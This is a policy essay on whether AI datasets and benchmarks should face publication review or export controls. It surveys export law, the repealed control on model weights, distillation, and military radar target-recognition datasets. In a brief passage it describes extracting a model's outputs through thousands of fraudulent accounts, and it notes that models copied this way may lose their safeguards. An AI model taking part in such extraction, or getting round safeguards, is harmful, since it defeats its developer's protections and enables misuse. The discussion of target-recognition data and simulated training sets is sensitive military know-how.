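# Should datasets and benchmarks fall under dual-use publication and export controls?

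## What are datasets and benchmarks, and what would it mean to control them?

A dataset is a collection of examples, raw or labelled, from which an AI model can learn. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, which researchers use to measure what a model can do. Thousands of datasets and benchmarks are free to download from public websites, and companies build others privately and sell them for large sums. Governments and laboratories that restrict AI have mostly restricted the chips used for training and the finished models. Whether datasets and benchmarks belong under similar rules is a newer question. It is hard to discuss without first distinguishing several things called "data" and two different reasons for withholding data.

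### From examples to a working model

A language model begins as a huge collection of random numbers. Training software feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers to make the actual word slightly more likely. After a very large number of these adjustments, the numbers, called the model's weights, hold what the model has learned. The weights are enough to run the model without the training text.

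Most developers don't publish how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what went into a model with 32 billion weights. The institute first trained the model on about 5.5 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), much of it from web pages and academic papers. It then used two further sets of 100 billion tokens each, one rich in mathematics and code, the other in long documents. After that, it used about 2.25 million questions with worked answers, 200,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and roughly 100,000 practice questions on which an automatic grader scored the model's attempts. The run took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour.

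The worked answers, pairs and practice questions are tiny compared with the raw text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the raw text for the smaller Olmo 3 model at 23.7 terabytes and the later material for the whole Olmo 3 family at 180 gigabytes. The later material is less than one percent of the size and would fit on a memory card, yet training on it accounts for much of the change from a text predictor to a model that follows instructions and solves problems.

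An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues helps show how closely a given set of examples maps onto a given ability. They trained one model on 100,000 reasoning examples, and another on the same examples plus up to 100,000 more of following precise instructions. The second model scored 70.4 on a test of precise instruction-following, compared with 35.7 for the first. Their scores on a mathematics test were nearly identical (74.5 and 74.6), and the second model did worse on one coding test (25.0 compared with 35.4). The extra examples were of the same sort as the instruction-following test, so this is close to the best case for the idea that particular data gives particular abilities.

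### Five kinds of data

The raw text and images that a web crawler or camera gathers reveal little about how anyone intends to use them. An archive of street photographs, for example, could help train a parking app or a targeting system.

A labelled dataset gives the correct answer for each item, such as that a scan shows a tumour or that a vehicle is a tank. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observes that as developers structure and label raw data, their goals become steadily more visible in it. This gives officials some evidence of a dataset's purpose when they have to classify it. Military recognition systems depend on large image collections of this general type. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, describes a Ukrainian platform with about 5 million battlefield images and video frames, which developers use to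 train models to recognise tanks, artillery, drones and other objects.

Expert demonstrations record a skilled person doing a whole task, such as a lawyer revising a contract and giving the reasons for each change. A model trained on them learns by imitation. Little of this data is on the internet to scrape, because most professionals never write down how they work, so data companies pay specialists to produce it.

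A training environment is a simulated workplace or task with an automatic grader, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model receives a table of raw figures and an instruction to summarise revenue by region. It clicks and types, the grader compares the result with a reference solution, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to favour whatever worked. Tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and a faithful replica of a complex office product can cost around $300,000. An environment also has to suit the model, which learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees wanted a starting success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. An environment that is valuable to one laboratory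 can therefore be useless to another with a weaker model.

Finally, a dataset can consist of outputs copied from another model. Training a model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation, and it is routine. The worked answers in Olmo 3 came largely from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both Chinese models with freely available weights, and the American team had to filter out answers whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. Distillation can also happen against the wishes of the stronger model's owner. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made the attribution itself, from its account records, and it competes with the firms it accuses. But the method itself is not in doubt, and it means that someone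 can create a dataset simply by asking a model many questions.

### What a benchmark contains

A benchmark consists of tasks, an answer key and a grader. In a multiple-choice test, the key is a list of letters and the grader is a line of code. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, each task is to fix a bug in a real software project, the key is a set of checks that a correct fix must pass, and the grader runs those checks. For open-ended answers, the grader may be a language model with a marking scheme. The American standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), calls such benchmarks "a common measurement instrument" and says they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

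If software adjusts the model's weights after each score, the benchmark becomes a training environment, even if its files stay the same. Barber and Denain report that laboratories use the same environments for practice, for measurement and for producing demonstrations. One employee of a company that builds them guessed that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a suite that developers can use to train or test agents. To make it, the data company Mercor had 256 professionals, including former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers, spend five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software.

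The resemblance is strongest for tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, excludes these tests from its guide to automated evaluation, partly because they raise questions about the sealed computer system in which the agent works. A multiple-choice quiz has no such system, but it can still serve as training data once somebody pairs the questions with their answers.

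A benchmark remains a test only as long as developers refrain from training on it. A model that has already seen the questions gets an inflated score, so careful developers remove them from the training data. The Olmo team searched its later training material for overlaps with its tests and removed any item that contained at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences. Testers can also keep the questions secret, as NIST does in a programme that PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes. Because the same material can be used for training or testing, a rule is hard to draft. If it covers training environments but exempts benchmarks, sellers can relabel their products to avoid it. If it covers both, it also applies to the tools people use to find out whether a model is dangerous.

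### Dual use and uplift

Export officials tend to call something dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, while biologists tend to mean that it can be used for both good and harm. Both definitions are broad enough to include a set of street photographs or a chemistry textbook. Calling a dataset dual-use means that somebody could misuse it, but does not establish whether having it would help them do so.

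Uplift is the gain in someone's ability to do something, compared with what they could do using the best available substitute. Suppose ten beginners try to bake a soufflé with no help, and one succeeds. Of ten who watch free videos, six succeed. Of ten who buy a certain cookbook, seven do. The cookbook's uplift is one more success in ten, measured against the videos rather than against no help, because a beginner without the book would have watched the videos. The uplift may be zero for a professional pastry chef, and it would shrink for everyone if the videos improved.

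Researchers who study how AI affects human performance have struggled with this comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some writers use "uplift" for any improvement in human performance and others only for dangerous gains, and recommends that every study name the system, the outcome, the people and the alternative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) makes the comparison well. Over eight weeks of laboratory sessions, one group of novices had language models and the internet, and another had the internet with all known AI tools blocked. Because the internet is the substitute, the study isolates what the models add to it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on existing benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. This use of benchmarks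 is one reason a rule against them could make uplift harder to detect.

With a dataset, there is an extra step. The data must first make a model better than other data would, and the model must then make a person or an army more capable than other tools would. A dataset can improve a model without making anyone more capable, so anyone who argues for restricting a dataset should address both steps.

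### Two families of control

Publication review is a check by a funder, journal, laboratory or committee on whether and how to release a result or a dataset. The reviewers ask whether anyone at all should have the material, or whether it should go only to vetted users. Export control is a state rule that requires a licence for the transfer of listed items or knowledge abroad or to foreigners, or forbids it outright. A licensing officer asks which foreigners may have the material and for what purpose, and is content for people at home to use it. (Export law has its own definition of the "technology" it covers, and it generally exempts what is already public, so a decision to publish can take a dataset out of its reach.)

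Publication review is meant to prevent misuse by anyone, at home or abroad. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) sorts biological data into five tiers. The bottom tier holds the vast majority of the data and carries no restrictions. The top tier holds data on altered viruses that come from families capable of causing a human pandemic and that experiments have shown to spread more easily, cause more severe disease or better escape immunity. A model trained on such data might help someone design a worse virus, and the danger is much the same wherever that person lives. An export ban would not prevent misuse within the country that produced the data.

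The simulated spreadsheet program, by contrast, teaches tasks such as summarising revenue by region, which would not help a terrorist, and a review committee would quickly approve it. Dagher nonetheless wants to stop American companies from selling such environments to Chinese laboratories, because they make AI agents better at valuable work and the United States is ahead in building them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, likewise complains that American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Both fear giving a rival state a strategic advantage, even if each item is harmless in itself. Dagher's proposed rule would exempt any environment or dataset open to the general public, which would make no sense if the aim were to prevent misuse.

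States can also give some foreigners access and not others. Ukraine will let up to 12 British defence companies train models on its battlefield images, but the data will not leave the protected system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). Other cases raise both worries. Anthropic objects to the copying of its models' outputs. It argues that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so anyone might misuse them, and that copying erodes the lead that chip controls are meant to protect.

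### The case for control and the case against

Supporters of control can argue that data is one of the few ingredients a government or laboratory can still withhold, since computing power and code are, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, widely accessible. Only a small portion of data is hazardous, so most science could carry on as before, but that portion has to be withheld from the start because nobody can recall a dataset after release. Commercial sales also look manageable, because by an industry count that Dagher cites, four American companies have more than 75 percent of the market for specialised training data, and they serve a handful of well-known customers. On this view, it is strange to forbid the sale of a chip to a rival but allow the sale of the data used to train models on it. Some data will leak, just as some chips are smuggled, but a control that stops only part of the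 trade can still be worth having if it raises a rival's costs. The rule would also have to cover benchmarks that can double as training environments, or it would be easy to dodge.

An opponent of controls can agree that data matters but deny that any rule will pick out the right data to control. SIPRI warns that export controls could not cover all transfers of widely applicable training data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Narrow controls avoid that problem, but they depend on knowing which data produces which ability. Bloomfield and colleagues present their tiers as hypotheses, and say the scheme will need revision if models can generalise well enough from ordinary genetic sequences. Data is also far easier to replace than a chip, because a rival can collect it, commission it from its own experts or distil it from someone else's model. Controls would also harm people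 with no bad intentions, such as vaccine researchers who need pathogen data and outside testers who need benchmarks to check companies' claims about their models. Finally, because a dataset is information, a government that restricts its publication is restricting speech.

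## What does export law already say about datasets?

Governments wrote their export laws with goods such as machine tools and missile parts in mind, and those laws usually cover a dataset only if it is connected to such goods. An official classifying a set of images starts from a list of weapons and sensitive equipment. The images need a licence if they contain specific information needed to build or operate an item on the list. Kolja Brockmann, who examined the subject for SIPRI in 2026, finds that this approach can cover training data but leaves a lot to interpretation, and that many states are unclear about how to apply it.

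### The Wassenaar test

Most of the control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. The arrangement is not legally binding, so each member writes the lists into its own law. A dual-use entry typically describes an item by what it can do, for example a camera above a certain sensitivity, and further entries cover the related software and technology.

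"Technology" here means "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". It can take the form of blueprints, formulae, tables or manuals, and Brockmann thinks it could conceivably include training data. But a licence is necessary only if the information is "required" for the item to reach the performance that put it on the list. The arrangement defines this as the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for that performance. Instructions for making the sensitive camera's unusual sensor are controlled because the sensor gives the camera its sensitivity. The camera's makers also need to know how to solder a circuit board, but that information isn't "required" in this sense because soldering is used in ordinary electronics too and does not make a camera sensitive.

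According to Brockmann, basic machine-learning algorithms usually fail this test, even when the finished model is controlled, because they have so many other uses. Much training data should fail it for the same reason.

The official compares the dataset with the listed item and ignores what else a buyer could get, so the test doesn't measure uplift. A dataset can therefore be "required" even if a rival sells a near-copy, and a large general collection can escape control even if it would greatly help an army. Governments consider substitutes earlier, when they choose what to list. Under the American statute on dual-use exports, officials must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, what a control would do to its development at home, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

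Software has a separate test: it is controlled if a list describes it directly, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. A folder of labelled images contains no program, so it can only be controlled as technology. Training environments and benchmark graders are programs, so the software test applies to them. The simulated spreadsheet that laboratories buy for their models to practise on has no connection to any listed item. But Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) gives the example of software specially designed for certain unmanned submersibles, which the American list covers. A simulator in which a model learns to steer one could well fall under that description.

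### Labels as evidence of purpose

"Required" and "specially designed" both depend on what a thing is for, so Brockmann puts much weight on the goals that labelling reveals. An official can look at how someone sorted, trimmed and labelled the data, and judge how closely it matches a function of a listed item. This judgment is easier when arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a private set, as many do, because there is little doubt about the purpose of a set made to order for a weapon.

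Brockmann admits that this approach has limits. Some datasets are deliberately general, and a company can sell one off the shelf to customers who include the makers of military systems. The labels would not reveal that use. A buyer can also add the revealing labels after the export. For example, a foreign army could buy ten million unlabelled photographs and turn them into a purpose-built dataset by paying its own analysts to mark the tanks. The test works best on data that a weapons maker would probably keep secret anyway.

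Brockmann would like governments to publish guidance on when training data counts as "required", and to add list entries for sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make the accompanying data easier to classify. New entries have been hard to agree on. As Viski, Jones and colleagues (2020) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls*, Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar states in 2013 to control software for breaking into computers. American companies objected so strongly to the US version that the United States withdrew it and renegotiated the control, which by 2017 was narrower and had many more exemptions. Viski, Jones and colleagues also counted data among six possible routes for controlling AI transfers, but expected early list-based controls to be ineffective in most situations, particularly those meant to protect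 economic competitiveness.

### What the exemptions release

Wassenaar controls on technology generally do not apply to basic scientific research or to information in the public domain. Information is in the public domain if it is available without restrictions on sharing it further, and copyright is not such a restriction. Most of the datasets that researchers use are therefore exempt, because anyone can download them.

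The United States has two versions of these exemptions because it has two export control systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations, and the State Department licenses weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

The Commerce rules do not control information published on a website open to the public. They also exempt the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication. This exemption does not necessarily cover data used in the research. If a company lends a university a controlled dataset for an open project, the paper may be exempt while the dataset remains controlled.

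Private data can legally count as exported even if it never leaves the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, although permanent residents do not count as foreigners under this rule. Steptoe points out that an AI company could easily break the rule. Companies often send data to labellers abroad, and their research teams include people from many countries. If a training set contains controlled material, either practice may need a licence.

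The arms regulations are stricter than the Commerce rules. Lawfare explains that the Commerce rules offer various exceptions for exports to allies, while the arms regulations require government authorisation for virtually any export of "technical data" to a foreigner. Technical data is any information required to design, develop, produce or operate a weapon. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* says a training set may qualify if it reflects the performance specifications of a listed weapon, encodes targeting parameters or includes simulation results from controlled mission scenarios. The file type is irrelevant. According to Lawfare, the arms regulations can interfere with AI safety testing, since even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about whether a model could help weaponise anthrax may raise a licensing problem. A benchmark with detailed correct answers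 to such questions would presumably raise the same problem. The regulations also restrict services. Hinckley Allen (2023) notes that Americans may not provide services to a foreigner who is developing an AI-based weapon, which would seem to include labelling its training data.

The arms regulations also have a public-domain exemption, but it is narrower. It covers, for example, information the public can get from bookshops, libraries or open conferences, and material released with the approval of the responsible government agency. Unlike the Commerce rules, the arms regulations don't expressly mention posting on the internet as a way of publishing, which matters a good deal for datasets.

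The European Union's current dual-use regulation, adopted in 2021, uses the Wassenaar definitions and exemptions. It treats making controlled technology available online to someone outside the Union as an export, so putting controlled files in a shared folder can require a licence. Weapons and their technical data fall under the member states' own military lists. Other laws, including an American rule on bulk personal data and China's catalogue of restricted technologies, restrict data for different reasons.

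### Control by destination

Catch-all controls apply to unlisted software and technology if the exporter knows, or learns from the government, that they will be put to a forbidden use. According to SIPRI, the usual international version covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo.

American export law has a provision that could matter more for data than anything on the control lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is mainly about chips, but it also warns that an American may need a licence to provide any support, or perform any contract, that may assist the training of an AI model for a company with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. This applies if the American knows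 that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. On that wording, an American company that labels images for such a model would need a licence even if the images were public.

The condition also excludes most of the trade that worries people in Washington. A company that sells a simulated office to a Chinese laboratory does not meet it if the company has no reason to think the model is meant for a spy agency.

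A catch-all on unlisted "technology" may not cover general data, because it is debatable whether a collection of holiday photographs, for example, is information necessary to develop any product. If it isn't, controls that depend on transferring a controllable item don't apply. The rule about an American's support doesn't depend on whether the data counts as technology, because it covers the person's activity.

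### Two datasets, classified

Suppose an American company makes an anti-tank missile with a radar seeker, the device in the nose that finds and follows the target. The company records 50,000 radar images with the seeker, has its analysts label every vehicle in them, and trains the missile's recognition software on the labeled images. Another company has gathered ten million captioned street photographs from around the world, a few of which show tanks on parade, and put them online for anyone to download.

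The official first checks whether each dataset relates to a listed item. The missile and its seeker are on the U.S. Munitions List, so the radar images fall under the arms regulations. The street photographs, collected to train image software in general, don't relate to any listed item.

The next step is to establish how the information is linked to the item. The company recorded the radar images with the seeker itself and labelled them so that the seeker could tell a tank from a truck. They are specific information for developing a weapon, and they probably reveal how well the seeker's radar works. The company might argue that another set of radar images would have done just as well, but the images are still technical data because the legal test does not depend on whether substitutes exist. The street photographs do not pass this step. Their images of tanks on parade might help train a recognition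 system, but they are not peculiarly responsible for the performance of any weapon.

Even if an official classed the street photographs as controlled, the public-domain exemption would apply. The exemptions don't cover the radar images, because they are private and serve a practical purpose. The company therefore needs authorisation to send the images to a labelling firm in another country or to let a foreign engineer open them at its own office.

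The answer for the street photographs could change if their owner withdrew them from the internet and sold them by subscription. They would still be unlisted, but they would no longer be public. If a subscriber were building a targeting system for the army of an embargoed country, a catch-all control might require a licence because of the buyer's project, provided that such photographs count as technology at all, which is uncertain.

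Suppose an employee posts the radar images online. The State Department holds, as it set out in a 2015 proposal to amend the arms regulations, that nobody may release technical data to the public without government authorisation. On this view, the posting is an illegal export and doesn't put the images in the public domain in the legal sense, however many people download them. The employee could face prosecution, but foreign engineers would still have the images. It is less certain that the government could also punish a stranger who reposts them, partly because the Constitution limits restrictions on speech.

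The result would be different if the radar had been a dual-use device under the Commerce rules, such as a civilian instrument sensitive enough to be listed. With narrow exceptions, those rules no longer control unclassified technology once it is published, and they do not generally require a licence to publish it. The company could then lawfully post the whole dataset without a licence, unless a contract or another law forbade it, even though it would need one to sell the unpublished images to a customer in China.

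This result is odd for anyone worried about misuse, but it makes more sense as a protection for open science. In practice, commercial interest limits the damage, because a company that has spent a lot on a dataset seldom wants to give it away. But export control still depends on someone else, such as a funder or the owner, deciding to keep the data private.

### The control on model weights

The United States once put a product of AI training, the weights of certain advanced models, on its export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the control in January 2025 as part of a larger regulation, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, that was mostly about chips. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, with several exclusions that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarise. Models with freely available weights were exempt, and so were closed models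 less powerful than the best open ones, even above the threshold. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights to most of the world without a licence.

The new entry listed model weights but not the data used to train them. Elsewhere, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* did address inputs to training, with a warning to providers of computing services to be alert when certain foreign customers wanted to train a model covered by the entry. A company that supplied such a customer with worked examples would not have been exporting weights.

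The control took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditing agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, although people often describe the announcement as its repeal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, and confirms that it was never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed the list entry for weights.

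There is therefore no record of how such a control performs, but its design is still instructive. Officials can check a count of operations against a company's computing records, but no similar number exists for data. A threshold in gigabytes would cover Olmo 3's raw text and miss the far smaller datasets that did much to make the model useful. The exclusion for closed models that open ones had overtaken would be easier to copy. Applied to data, it would exempt any private dataset no better than what is free to download, although someone would have to measure the quality of both.

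The rest of the list contains few other examples to follow. Cremean describes existing American controls on AI software as confined to niche products, such as software for training systems to analyse satellite images, which became subject to controls in 2020.

### When a model writes the data

Export law is harder to apply to distillation datasets because they consist of text that a model has produced. Lawyers have only begun to work out whether that text can be controlled technology.

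An article in Just Security argues that the origin of information should not affect whether export controls apply to it. It reasons that a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document, and that the American definitions of technical data do not depend on who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested whether publicly available models could generate such information, with help from an expert who used to analyse export classifications for the State Department. The article reports that the models could. If its reading of the definitions is right, a collection of a model's answers about missile guidance could be technical data even though no engineer wrote any of it.

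Steptoe is less sure, at least about models trained only on public sources. Public information is exempt, and it would be strange for it to become controlled just because a model had gathered it in one place. But a model might combine several general descriptions, each too vague to count as technology, into one detailed enough to qualify. In 2024 the firm thought that controlling a mere compilation would go well beyond the Commerce Department's existing guidance, and expected the question to become more pressing as models became capable of new ideas. Models can now produce many new ideas, so the argument that they can only rearrange public information is much weaker.

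Training a model on controlled material increases the developer's export-control risk because the model is more likely to reproduce it. Researchers have prompted models to output passages directly from their training data. American rules can also apply to foreign products that contain American technology, once that technology exceeds a set share of the product's value. Steptoe doubts that anyone could calculate that share for a model's answer, since it may be impossible to tell which pieces of data produced it.

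In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of June 12 that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The letter followed reports that the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities could be bypassed. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

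Mayer Brown finds the legal reasoning hard to follow. Information must be necessary for developing, producing or using an item to count as technology, and the letter names no item. The department had also said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would grant the power that the letter relies on. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

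The letter cites two powers. Under one of them, the department can tell a particular company that it needs a licence for any item subject to the Commerce rules, listed or not, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. A training environment is software, and a private one made in the United States is subject to those rules. The department could therefore send a similar letter to a company that sells training environments if it could point to such a risk.

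## How much military capability can a dataset carry?

The arms regulations control the missile company's radar images because of their link to a weapon, without requiring anyone to show that the images would help another army. Researchers have partly measured how much such images would help. In automatic target recognition, where software identifies the vehicle in a picture, they publish accuracy scores even when a defence ministry pays for the work. The field is also a favourable case for the view that data carries military capability, because the task is narrow, its military use is obvious, and good examples are hard to get.

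### Why good examples are scarce

Much of the public evidence concerns synthetic aperture radar. An aircraft or satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves, and software combines the echoes into an image. The radar works at night and through cloud, and metal vehicles show up well. But the image looks little like a photograph. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points that changes as the radar moves around it.

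According to Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, a training set needs views from all around the vehicle, in fine steps. It also has to suit the particular radar, because frequency and noise alter the image, and account for the ground, because pulses bounce between the soil and the hull. The vehicle itself changes as turrets turn, doors open and crews remove fuel tanks. There are so many combinations that the team considers it infeasible to measure them all, even without camouflage nets.

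Radar images of civilian vehicles are relatively easy to collect, because a research team can hire the vehicles and park them where it likes. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese project that used a drone to collect 194,324 radar images of 40 types of car, bus and truck in five kinds of terrain. Eight people spent six months collecting the data, and 14 labellers and two inspectors then worked on it for about four months. The whole project took nearly two years. Any serious army could run a project of this size, but it can't hire its enemy's air-defence launchers, and the rarest vehicles are often the most important to find. It has to capture enemy vehicles, buy them from a third country or observe them from a distance, and it then needs people who can tell one variant from another.

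### What governments gave away

Despite this scarcity, the United States has published some of its data. In the 1990s the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA collected and released MSTAR, as *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) recounts. It has radar images of ten vehicles, mostly Soviet designs such as the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The release came with a standard experiment, in which researchers train on images taken from one height and test on images taken from a slightly lower one. That let research groups compare their methods on the same vehicles and gave the Pentagon a good deal of outside research for little money. The agencies withheld some of the images. In 2019 American researchers added SAMPLE, which pairs real radar images with simulated ones and includes the American M1 and M60 tanks.

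American intelligence agencies did something similar with satellite photographs. Functional Map of the World, sponsored by the intelligence research agency IARPA, has about a million images labelled by how each site is used, with categories including airports and military facilities. xView, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's innovation unit released in 2018, has about a million labelled objects of 60 kinds, such as cargo trucks, ships and excavators. Both came with public prize contests, which were a cheap way to get outsiders to work on the agencies' own problems.

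Foreign militaries benefited as well. Liu and colleagues work at the National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the Chinese armed forces. They followed MSTAR's scheme for classifying military vehicles and combined its images with their own to make a test with 50 vehicle types. They report that more than half of the studies in radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR. Camus and colleagues include staff of the French defence ministry, which funded their work.

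So the fear that a rival's army will use open military data is well founded. What the rival gained is less clear. MSTAR gave everyone a common test, and much of the resulting research was public, so Americans could use it too. The Chinese team now considers MSTAR outdated and gives away a dataset more than ten times as large. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists open radar images of vehicles from the United States, Denmark and China. A rival can also collect its own images. Liu and colleagues mention a closed Chinese set for which researchers flew a radar over eight military vehicles and an aeroplane at a national defence park. Withdrawing MSTAR today would achieve very little. Keeping it secret in the 1990s might have slowed foreign researchers for some years, but it would have slowed American universities too.

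### The right vehicle from the wrong angle

Target recognition remains an unsolved problem, even though models reach almost 99 percent accuracy on MSTAR's standard test. Most of the public images come from one location, so a model can score well partly by recognising the grass. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of methods tested on MSTAR, calls these shared backgrounds a major deficiency.

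The Chinese dataset gives a better idea of how much matched data helps. Liu and colleagues first split their images at random, so that training and test images came from the same mixture of places and angles. The best of ten models identified the vehicle type 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing. They then changed one condition at a time between training and test, while keeping the vehicle types the same.

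| Condition that differed in the test | Training images | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Steepness of the view | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Terrain | 19,584 | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar saw the vehicle | 18,636 | 29.0% |

The smaller training sets explain only a little of this. The polarisation and steepness tests used equally large training sets, yet accuracy was nearly twice as high in the polarisation test. That test is mild because the radar records every polarisation on the same pass, so the model has in effect already seen the scene. In the terrain test, the models trained on vehicles on sand and bare soil and then had to find the same types among buildings and trees, and the accuracy of the model that had scored 96.4 percent fell to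 19.5 percent.

These tests are hard because their 40 civilian types often resemble one another, and telling a tank from a truck should be easier. Still, they suggest that a dataset's military value depends heavily on who uses it. An army that flies a different route over different terrain may get little from even a very large collection. The number of images is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and a reviewer would learn more from how closely the images match a likely user's sensors and surroundings.

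### How far substitutes go

An army without access to a vehicle can try to simulate its radar images. Camus and colleagues downloaded ordinary 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles from the internet and gave their surfaces generic radar properties. Their simulator then computed a radar image at every half-degree around each vehicle, from three heights. This produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a chip sold for gaming computers. They trained recognition models on only these images and tested them on 3,203 real ones from MSTAR.

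The models got 86 percent right. Accuracy rose to 87 percent with 30 versions of the ground, varying in roughness and moisture, and that larger set took less than four hours to make. With another team's simulated data, accuracy on the same vehicles had reached almost 71 percent in 2025. Physical details matter a good deal. When the French team left out pulses bouncing between vehicle and ground, accuracy fell to 78 percent.

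Models trained on real MSTAR images reach 99 percent accuracy, while those trained on simulated images reach about 87 percent. These figures come from different experiments, though, and testing on the same grass background seen in training raises the accuracy of the models trained on real images. For a user who will encounter these vehicles elsewhere, the advantage of real data may be smaller than 12 points.

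The authors conclude that generating and labelling datasets "is no longer a bottleneck", which is fair for ten well-known vehicles standing in a field. But a simulation can only be as good as the modeller's knowledge of the target, and nobody can download an accurate model of a launcher that its owner has kept hidden. Models trained on the simulated half of SAMPLE scored almost 95 percent on its real images. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out one reason, which is that SAMPLE's makers had digital models of the actual vehicles the radar measured. When the French researchers made the conditions slightly less favourable, the score dropped to 66 percent.

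The French team also needed real images to test its simulator. It compared settings by their scores on MSTAR, and without those 3,203 real images it could not have known whether to trust the 21,600 simulated ones. A small set of real measurements can therefore be valuable even to someone who never trains on it.

General-purpose models are the other obvious substitute. One of the models that Liu and colleagues tested had been pretrained on a large, varied collection of radar images. In the random split it scored 96.4 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for the same design without pretraining. In new terrain its lead shrank to 3.7 points, with scores of 19.5 and 15.8 percent. Pretraining helped much more when the specific training data already closely matched the test data.

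They also tried the reverse, training models first on their images of civilian vehicles. Given only five examples of each new class, models first trained on the vans and buses did much better on other sets of vehicles and aircraft than models first trained on ordinary photographs, though there was no clear benefit for ships. This is a problem for the approach Brockmann proposes in export law, which treats labels as evidence of purpose. An official would find only civilian labels in this dataset, yet it could reduce the number of rare military images a weapons maker needs. General vision models should be able to replace more of the specialised data for drone video than for radar, because drone video is closer to the ordinary photographs they learn from.

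### Ukraine's footage

Ukraine has a huge number of pictures of enemy equipment in use, which the radar researchers lack. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system that gathers video from over 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours since 2022. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 228 years of combat footage powers next-generation AI drones* (2024) reported that the collection grows by 5 to 6 terabytes a day.

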